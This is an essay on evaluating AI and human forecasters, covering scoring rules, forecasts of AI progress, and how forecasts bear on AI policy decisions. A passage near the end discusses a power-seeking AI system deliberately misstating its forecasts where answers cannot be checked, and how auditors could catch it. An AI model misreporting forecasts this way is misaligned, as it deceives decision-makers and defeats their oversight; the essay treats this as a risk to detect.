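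In the game Freeciv, researchers can skip ahead to check long-range forecasts without waiting. Lee and colleagues found that nine models had an average Brier score of 0.205 on events 30 turns ahead and 0.264 on events 210 turns ahead. The second score is worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. This suggests caution about long-range AI forecasts, though a game turn doesn't correspond to a fixed number of years.

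### Choosing questions and giving reasons

A tournament can't penalize anyone for failing to raise a question. AI can produce many questions. *World modeling the US vs Anthropic standoff on Claude Fable* used AI research in 2026 to study a dispute between the American government and Anthropic over one of its models. It lists 33 questions that it considers critical, some of them conditional, and judges this too many for a person or a crowd to forecast well. An AI system can answer all 33, but even a list that long may leave out the right question.

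A fair test would have to judge the questions before anyone knew what happened. Researchers could give an AI system and a team of analysts the same news and let each submit ten questions about the next six months. They could then check whether the questions covered the events that officials later wished they had prepared for. The limit of ten matters because a list of a thousand questions would cover nearly everything without helping anyone. Officials' hindsight would still influence the result, and a question about a danger that never arrived might have been worth asking.

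Tetlock and colleagues point out that nobody can define the full set of important questions, so researchers can't draw a random sample from it. They suggest that people with opposing views take turns choosing questions they expect the other side to find hard. An organisation could do something similar by having analysts and an AI system each look for questions the other had missed. It would then choose the questions whose answers could change a decision.

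The reasons behind a forecast can matter as much as the number. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two people in 1997 who both give an 18% chance that North Korea will have nuclear weapons in ten years. The first thinks the regime has a 20% chance of surviving and a 90% chance of building a bomb if it does. The second reverses the two figures. A tournament would give both forecasters the same score, but a government that believed the first would prepare for a collapse, while one that believed the second would prepare for decades of dealing with a regime that probably has no bomb.

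An AI system's reasons don't always match its forecast. When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian prices in the 1980s in Merrill and colleagues' tests, it wrote that a currency reform could end the hyperinflation. But its forecast followed the trend, and its middle estimate was about seven million times too high. An economist could have learned more from the remark about currency reform than from the forecast, but a reader who trusted the forecast because the explanation sounded balanced would have been badly misled.

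The reasons for a forecast are also hard to judge once the outcome is known. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* notes that researchers can't repeat a live forecast because the available information keeps changing, which exposes their explanations of failures to hindsight bias. In the study, AI systems therefore search a fixed collection of documents, so researchers can rerun the same forecast many times and see whether an error recurs. This helps developers find faults, but it doesn't establish whether reasons improve an official's decisions. To test that, researchers could randomly assign officials to receive a probability, the reasons or both, and compare their decisions.

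### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A warning can look wrong because people acted on it. Suppose an epidemic has a 60% chance of overwhelming hospitals if the government does nothing and a 5% chance if it closes schools. A forecaster says 60%, the government closes schools in response, and the hospitals cope. Her Brier score is 0.36. A rival who said 5% gets a better score, 0.0025, although the risk fell to 5% only because the government acted on her forecast instead of his.

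Even if the forecaster allows for the government's response, she may have no accurate number to publish. If the government closes schools whenever her published forecast is 30% or more, any forecast of at least 30% lowers the risk to 5%, and any lower forecast leaves it at 60%. Forecasts can also cause what they predict, as when a warning that a bank will fail prompts its customers to withdraw their money.

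The forecaster can avoid the contradiction by publishing two forecasts, 60% without closures and 5% with them, but only the second can be tested once schools close. Researchers could compare regions that closed schools with regions that didn't, but governments tend to act where the danger is greatest, which creates the same problem as the bread subsidy. A government that judges its forecasters only by their scores will therefore favour those who never raised an alarm.

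The same difficulty affects part of Merrill and colleagues' evidence. Their 50 simulated epidemics all ended after a public-health intervention that the models were given no information about. A model that projected further growth may have given a reasonable forecast of what would have happened without the intervention. This difficulty can't explain the measles results, which come from years before there was a vaccine.

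### Judging forecasts that can't resolve yet

Researchers can check whether a set of forecasts is consistent without waiting for the outcomes. The chances that a candidate will drop out before April, drop out later or stay in the race must add up to 100%, and the chance of a war by 2050 can't be lower than the chance of one by 2040. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, report that language models often break such rules, and describe a dataset by Paleka and colleagues that covers ten of them. More consistent forecasters also tended to have better Brier scores, though the correlation was above 0.9 for some rules and much weaker for others. One winner of a Metaculus bot tournament improved its forecasts by also asking about related possibilities. For a question about whether the economy would first shrink in autumn,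 for example, it also asked about summer and winter.

But consistent forecasts can still be wrong. A 1% risk of nuclear war each year implies a 63% risk over a century, if the years are independent, and a 0.1% risk implies 10%. Both pairs are consistent, so the check can't show which is more accurate. Developers could also train a model to pass the checks without making it more accurate, and passing would then be weak evidence of skill. Tetlock and colleagues found that nuclear specialists came closest to the compounding formula and were also more accurate. They describe these findings as correlations, and the formula assumes a constant risk, which may not be true.

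Another method compares early forecasts with later ones. If a panel will forecast the same event in five years with much better information, researchers can score today's forecast p by its squared distance from the panel's forecast r. When r is calibrated and takes into account everything that today's forecasters know, the expected Brier score splits into two parts:

E[(p − y)²] = E[(p − r)²] + E[(r − y)²]

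The second part is the same for everyone, so the forecaster who comes closest to the panel on average will also come closest to the outcome y. The comparison is also less noisy, because a panel's forecast varies less than an outcome that can only be 0 or 1.

This method relies on the panel's judgment. If the panel's members share a bias, as forecasters of AI progress may, the method rewards people who share it and penalizes more accurate forecasters. The panel might also consult the AI system being tested, which would then partly determine its own score. Using today's superforecasters instead of a later panel gives quicker results, but then an AI system can't outscore them, even though it may soon forecast better than they do.

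Forecasters' records on shorter questions also offer some guidance. Besides the 10-year question, Tetlock and colleagues asked in 1997 for the chance of nuclear war within 50 and 100 years. The specialists' average forecasts were close to the others', at 29% versus 30% for 50 years and 40% versus 42% for 100. One might give the specialists' longer forecasts more weight because they were more accurate over the first 25 years, but here that makes little difference. The 100-year forecasts won't resolve until 2097 unless a nuclear war happens first.

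## Forecasting AI progress, and decisions about transformative AI

Transformative AI means AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. It has no precedent and may be decades away, so nobody can have a track record of forecasting it. Forecasters do have a track record on smaller questions about AI progress, and they have often underestimated that progress.

The best-known evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran between June and October 2022. Its 169 participants were split roughly equally between superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They first forecast alone, then debated the questions within their own group and later in mixed groups, revising their forecasts throughout. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that the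 incentives rewarded accurate forecasts and arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The organisers hoped that the two groups would converge, but Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that they did not.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The table shows how much probability each group had given to what happened on four AI questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

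| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (contest mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Over all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because the superforecasters did better on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Expecting slower change than the experts made the superforecasters more accurate on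 these questions, though it had made them less accurate on AI.

Both groups easily beat educated members of the public, but individuals in the two groups did no better than two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen.

Some people forecast AI benchmark results well. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, tracked such forecasts from 2021 to 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt were the best calibrated, while superforecasters on another platform, Hypermind, underestimated progress the most. The 2023 ranking rests on only two benchmarks, but it is evidence that people could have avoided the largest errors by using public information.

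### Forecasts made since 2025

The Institute now repeatedly surveys AI specialists, superforecasters and members of the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The 2026 forecast missed by only a few problems, because the set had just 15. Earlier models had together solved three, and GPT-5.2 solved five.

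In April and May 2026, the panel forecast a measure by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates the length of the longest software task that an AI can complete 80% of the time, where length is the time a human expert needs. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This was above the public's forecast and close to the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

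The same panelists predicted when AI would manage eight-hour tasks. The medians were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. The record would have to double about 1.4 times to go from 3.1 hours to eight. If it doubled only once a year, it would get there around September 2027. Getting there at the end of 2030 would mean slowing to one doubling every 41 months. The experts' median therefore implies a slowdown, though they may have good reasons to expect one.

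Panelists also forecast when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. The median forecasts, published in February 2026, were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. Good Judgment quotes one superforecaster who warned that the last bit of improvement would be "brutally hard for AI". Five months later, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably matched the superforecasters. The panelists were forecasting when AI would beat that score, so none of their dates is wrong yet, but the public's median of 2033 already looks late.

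Superforecasters no longer consistently predict slower AI progress than experts do. They gave earlier dates than the experts for both eight-hour tasks and ForecastBench, but in the late-2025 survey the experts still tended to predict more progress when the two groups disagreed.

People who follow AI closely did better at forecasting benchmark results in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 people, whom the website AI Digest recruited mainly through social media and its newsletter. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

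| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
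| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

OpenAI's o3 model raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24% around the time of the survey, so some of these forecasters already knew about a large jump. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who didn't, so accuracy on next year's benchmarks doesn't show who is right about the next fifteen years.

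### Why the forecasts were too low

According to Astral Codex Ten, some forecasting researchers regard the superforecasters' errors on four AI results in the 2022 tournament as one big miss rather than four separate ones. If the results had been unrelated, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. But AI abilities tend to improve together, and if a single cause produced all four results, the chance could have been as high as 2.3%, the lowest of the four forecasts.

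The same reasoning affects how much more to trust the experts than the superforecasters on AI. The odds in favour of the experts' forecasts are about 65 to 1 if we treat the results as four separate tests, and about 4 to 1 if we treat them as one.

Low forecasts of spending on training are a plausible common cause of the underestimates of benchmark progress. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares the tournament's forecasts with figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. The superforecasters expected spending to grow by 6 to 11% a year and the experts by 6 to 20%, while Epoch's range was 34 to 91%. Over three years, annual growth of 11% multiplies spending by 1.4, and annual growth of 91% multiplies it by 7. Forecasters who expected the lower rate would probably have underestimated progress on every benchmark. Epoch's range was also partly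 a forecast, so the comparison doesn't show how accurate the tournament's forecasts were.

Forecasters should not repeat a single miss once they have learned from it. The benchmark forecasts for 2025 fit this account fairly well. The LEAP forecasts fit it less well, because panelists made them after three years of surprises, and within weeks results had passed or nearly passed one of the forecasts. With so few resolved questions, chance could still explain much of this.

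Another possibility is that the usual method fails when a field changes quickly. Good forecasters start with how often similar things have happened and adjust a little. Astral Codex Ten suggests that reasoning from one big idea, such as the observation that larger models perform better, may work better for AI, though it is normally a losing strategy. But that big idea is itself a trend in past data. Epoch AI found that people who underestimated scores on Cybench often hadn't extrapolated from past scores and had simply said the test looked hard. They needed a better comparison class, such as how quickly models had improved on similar tests.

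Extrapolation didn't always produce accurate forecasts. Many of the forecasters expected AI companies' revenue to grow two- or threefold, but it grew almost fivefold. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but that doesn't fully explain the error, because tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion would have produced only $19.2 billion.

The choice of questions also makes forecasters look worse, because they need questions with clear answers, and developers can train models more easily on clear tasks. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores ten predictions that its writer made in January about five kinds of task. By mid-August, mathematics was well ahead of her forecasts, games were a bit ahead, and video and logistics were roughly on track. AI systems had achieved a perfect score at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, but she knew of none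 that had organised a wedding. She notes that she picked the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which favours AI.

This can't be the whole explanation, since revenue is not a tidy benchmark and forecasters underestimated it more than they underestimated any test score. Still, it suggests that someone who corrects for past errors should raise forecasts of measurable abilities more than forecasts of social effects. Respondents to the 2025 survey overestimated public concern about AI by a factor of three.

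Lists of failed forecasts can also include forecasts whose outcomes have not been verified. Astral Codex Ten counts as a failure a 5% forecast that in 2026 AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems with a $1 million prize each. That forecast should not count as a miss until mathematicians have verified a proof. Planned Obsolescence applies a stricter test. It reports that AI agents settled more than a dozen open questions, and proof-checking software confirmed those results. Even so, its writer could not decide whether her 20% forecast of a paper fit for a top journal had come true, since some readers doubted that the AI could explain its proofs well enough to write one.

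### Do AI forecasters make the same mistake?

Astral Codex Ten says that the best AI and human forecasters have both underestimated AI progress. ForecastBench can't confirm this because the Institute's July 2026 results include no separate score for questions about AI.

There are reasons to expect a shared error. Language models learn from what people have written, including their forecasts, and developers often instruct them to start from base rates. Training data also ends months before anyone uses the model, so without a search it will underestimate the best current systems. But Merrill and colleagues found that capable models tended to project accelerating growth too far when given only the numbers. An AI forecaster might therefore predict too little progress when given experts' opinions and too much when given only a chart.

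Simple corrections don't seem to work. Researchers at the Institute told Astral Codex Ten that when a model is asked to adopt the views of people who expect very fast AI progress, it just gives higher numbers on every AI question, without working out what such progress would imply. That is little help to a user who wants to know whether an export control would still matter if progress were that fast.

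A direct test would be fairly cheap. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* proposes holding frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months ahead and recording each forecaster's accuracy. AI systems could compete alongside specialists and superforecasters. Policymakers would have the results soon enough to use them in deciding how much weight to give each group, at least for forecasts over that time range.

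Accuracy on the resolved questions may reveal little about larger risks. In the 2022 tournament, the Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of the danger to humanity by 2100. More questions resolve in 2030, including one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

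### What a forecast is worth

The rule for deciding when to close a port before a storm also shows how much a forecast is worth. If a precaution costs 1 and prevents a loss of 20, it is worth taking when the chance of the loss is above 1/20, or 5%. Someone who believes the chance is 4% skips the precaution and expects to lose 0.04 × 20 = 0.8.

Now suppose she can consult a calibrated forecaster who says 10% in 30% of cases and about 1.4% in the rest. These forecasts average 4%, the same as her original belief, but she can use them to see which cases are more dangerous.

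| Forecast | How often | Best choice | Expected cost in such a case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | Take the precaution | 1 |
| 1.4% | 70% | Do nothing | 0.29 |

Her expected cost is now 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.29, or 0.5. The forecaster saves her 0.3 on average, so she should pay up to that much for the advice. A perfect forecaster would save her 0.76, because she would take the precaution only in the 4% of cases that need it. A forecaster whose forecasts always fall between 3% and 4.9% is worth nothing to her, however well calibrated, because she would never take the precaution.

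A constant forecast of 4% has an average Brier score of 0.0384, and the useful forecaster averages 0.0369. The difference would look trivial on a leaderboard, but the useful forecaster cuts the decision-maker's expected cost by more than a third.

Errors near the threshold can make a forecast useless or even harmful. If the forecaster underestimates AI risks and says 4% when the true chance is 10%, the whole benefit disappears. If he exaggerates and says 6% when the true chance is 1.4%, the decision-maker takes the precaution every time and loses 1, more than the 0.8 she expected to lose without any advice.

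The result also depends on how well the precaution works. If it prevents only half the loss, it is worthwhile only when the probability of disaster is above 10%, and a forecast of 10% leaves her indifferent. She may then learn more from researching the precaution than from improving the forecast.

When a possible loss is very large, its exact probability can matter little to a decision. One of the 11 sceptics in a study of disagreement about AI risk told Astral Codex Ten that the group broadly agreed that even a risk of 0.1 to 1% was "frighteningly high". If a precaution costs a ten-thousandth of the loss it would prevent, anyone who puts the risk above 0.01% should take it. People who say 0.1% and people who say 20% can then support the same policy, so a forecast that settled their disagreement would not change the decision. The disagreement does matter for very expensive precautions, such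 as halting AI development for years.

### Decisions about AI

AI companies already tie some safeguards to risk thresholds. Under its 2023 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rated the danger from its models as low, medium, high or critical in several areas. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecaster gave a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high in 2025, and it did. Epoch AI calls this an underestimate, though a single event can't prove that. The forecast could still have helped in deciding whether to prepare safeguards early. If being caught without them is five times as bad as the burden of preparing them, preparation is worthwhile when the chance of needing them is above 20%.

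A government that uses a company's own ratings to trigger rules lets the company influence when those rules apply. In the survey, forecasters gave a 40% chance that OpenAI's rating for persuasion would rise, but OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, so the question never resolved.

For regulation, the important forecast is often when something will happen. Suppose a government wants a law in force before AI can reliably do eight-hour software tasks, and the law takes two years to pass. If it started two years before the LEAP median date, it would start in 2026, 2028 or 2035, depending on which group's forecast it used, and would have an even chance of being late. It should instead start once the chance of needing the law within two years exceeds the loss from acting early divided by the loss from acting late, which may be much earlier.

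LEAP's forecast for AGI shows how large the difference can be. The Institute defined AGI as a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance that it comes by 2039. Multiplying these medians gives a rough overall chance of 20% by 2039. A government that would regret being unprepared at those odds should plan for 2039, 11 years before the median date that headlines are most likely to report.

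Because no test for AGI would satisfy everyone, this question is about the panel's future opinion, which makes the answers easy to misread. According to the comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the Institute revised its first report after readers found an error in how it had framed another question of this type.

Research on science funding already uses forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) weighs the benefits of scientific progress against the danger that it will help someone cause a biological catastrophe. It treats the 2022 tournament's forecasts as the "gold standard" for estimating that danger, while acknowledging that superforecasters and experts disagreed substantially. A funder can first work out how high the risk would have to be for faster science to do more harm than good. The disagreement matters only if the two groups' estimates fall on opposite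 sides of that figure. The funder then has to choose which group to believe, and the tournament's short-run scores offer almost no help with that choice.

Forecasts of the order in which AI abilities will arrive could also guide funding. *The near-term potential of AI forecasting for public* suggests that if tools for understanding the long term are likely to arrive late, funders should push hard to develop them sooner. It adds that answering such questions requires something closer to a research project than the few hours most public forecasts receive.

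Comparing policies is harder, because the reasons a policy passes can be mistaken for its effects in a conditional forecast. Researchers at the Institute told Astral Codex Ten that an AI system might reduce this problem by forecasting many combinations of circumstances. Ten yes/no variables produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a team of people but manageable for an AI. At least one company tries something like this, although there are no studies of how well it works. For AI policy, the variables might include how fast models are improving and whether a rival country is ahead. But if the system underestimates AI progress, the same error could affect all 1,024 forecasts, and averaging them would not remove it.

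### The case for building the tools early

Forethought, a research organisation, argues that people worried about AI should speed up the development of tools that help society deal with it. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) lists forecasting systems among these, along with tools for negotiation and fact-checking. The main argument is that when AI improves quickly, its abilities can change greatly within a few months, so a small acceleration could give governments a good forecaster before a dangerous capability arrives. A small group can also build a useful tool on its own, whereas delaying a dangerous one usually requires many others to agree.

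Forethought suggests ways to do this, such as collecting training data, building better scaffolds and persuading companies to devote computing power to the work. It thinks that about 30% of people working on existential risk should focus on applications of this kind. In *Design sketches* (2026), it imagines "ambient superforecasting", in which anyone could get a high-quality probability as easily as a web search result.

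It also suggests that a trusted system with a strong record could help rival parties agree on what to expect. In the 2022 tournament, though, participants mostly kept their disagreements despite having months and an incentive to persuade one another. An AI system would have some advantages over those participants, because it could answer every objection and would have no reputation as a pessimist or optimist to defend. But people who distrust its developer may distrust its forecasts too.

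How much anyone can accelerate these tools depends on whether companies would build them anyway. Forethought concedes that extra effort may speed up the most profitable applications by only weeks or months, and its later *AI for AI for Epistemics* says that investors are probably already interested in forecasting. Tournament prizes, trading profits and hobbyists' success all support this. Charitable money would probably add more if it funded work that traders don't need, such as tests on long-range questions or models trained only on old texts.

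*AI for AI for Epistemics* gives another reason to start now. As AI takes over more of the research needed to build these tools, anyone with enough computing power will be able to make them quickly. The hard part will then be knowing which tools to trust. People tend to keep using what they already use, so an early but mediocre forecaster could keep its users after better ones appear, particularly if it recommends itself. Forethought considers this a greater danger for tools that judge misinformation than for forecasters, because anyone can check a forecaster's record.

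### Objections and replies

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that policymakers should not use these probabilities because they are speculation presented as measurement. Forecasters have no set of similar past events to count and no well-tested theory from which to calculate the risk. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the writer titotal similarly points out that a trend line fitted to deaths caused by AI so far would probably imply a tiny risk of extinction, but would describe current systems rather than the future ones people worry about.

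Molly Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, replies in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that probabilities let people check who has been right about AI progress, and that governments can use them alongside scenarios. This is a good defence of forecasts that resolve within a few years, but a weaker one of forecasts about extinction risk, because people's accuracy on short-term questions in the 2022 tournament did not predict their views of long-term danger.

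Decision-makers who reject the numbers still have to choose what to do. Aryeh Englander, commenting on the essay at AI Snake Oil, points out that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can confidently claim that restrictions would make it worse either. In the earlier example, a decision-maker who declines to state a probability and does nothing is acting as though the chance were below 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that governments ignore countless imaginable dangers, including alien invasion, and can't take precautions against them all. Treating AI differently from aliens requires some judgment of likelihood, but it need not be as exact as 4% or 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies compatible with a range of risk estimates, and Englander agrees with them on that.

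*The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) argues that even a strong tournament record proves little, because experts write tournament questions to be clear and measurable, while real decisions are messier. Breaking a decision into measurable parts helps only partly. A minister who wants to know whether hospitals will be safe can ask whether a model will reach some score on a cybersecurity test by June, but the answer won't settle the larger question. Epoch AI's results suggest how large the gap between benchmarks and real-world effects can be, since the forecasters who predicted FrontierMath performance almost exactly were off by half on revenue.

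The developers of AI forecasters may also have an interest in what the tools predict. A company that sells language models might benefit if officials expected AI to be safe, or if they expected a foreign rival to overtake it. The company could influence the forecasts subtly, for example through its choice of training data. Forethought recommends that organisations without such interests test the tools publicly, which costs much less than building them, and that developers make their systems open to inspection. It also suggests that organisations with a public purpose develop more of these tools, but acknowledges that such organisations rarely have the most money.

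The models themselves might deliberately misstate their forecasts. Forethought warns that an AI system seeking power could mislead people whenever they can't check its answers, though it cites no case of this in forecasting. In the example above, such a system could prevent a precaution by saying 4% instead of 10%. If it did this consistently on questions that resolve, an auditor would need about 90 of them, on average, before the outcomes were 20 times as likely under a 10% probability as under 4%. If it did so only on questions about AI in the distant future, the outcomes would come too late to expose it.

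Officials could compare forecasts from several developers' models with forecasts from people who had not seen the models' answers. They could also ask for the evidence behind each forecast and check it separately. Agreement among the models would be only partly reassuring, because models trained on similar text may share an unintended bias. Forethought thinks forecasts that change the events they describe will be a serious problem only once people trust AI forecasters a great deal, which leaves time to prepare.

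False precision is easier to deal with. Suppose an AI system reports a 5.5% chance of the loss because two explanations seem equally likely, one implying 1% and the other 10%. If the decision-maker has to choose today, the average is all she needs, and since it is above 5%, she pays 1 for the precaution. If she can wait, finding out which explanation is right would reduce her expected cost to 0.6, so she should be willing to spend up to 0.4 on research first. She can't work this out if the system reports only the 5.5%.
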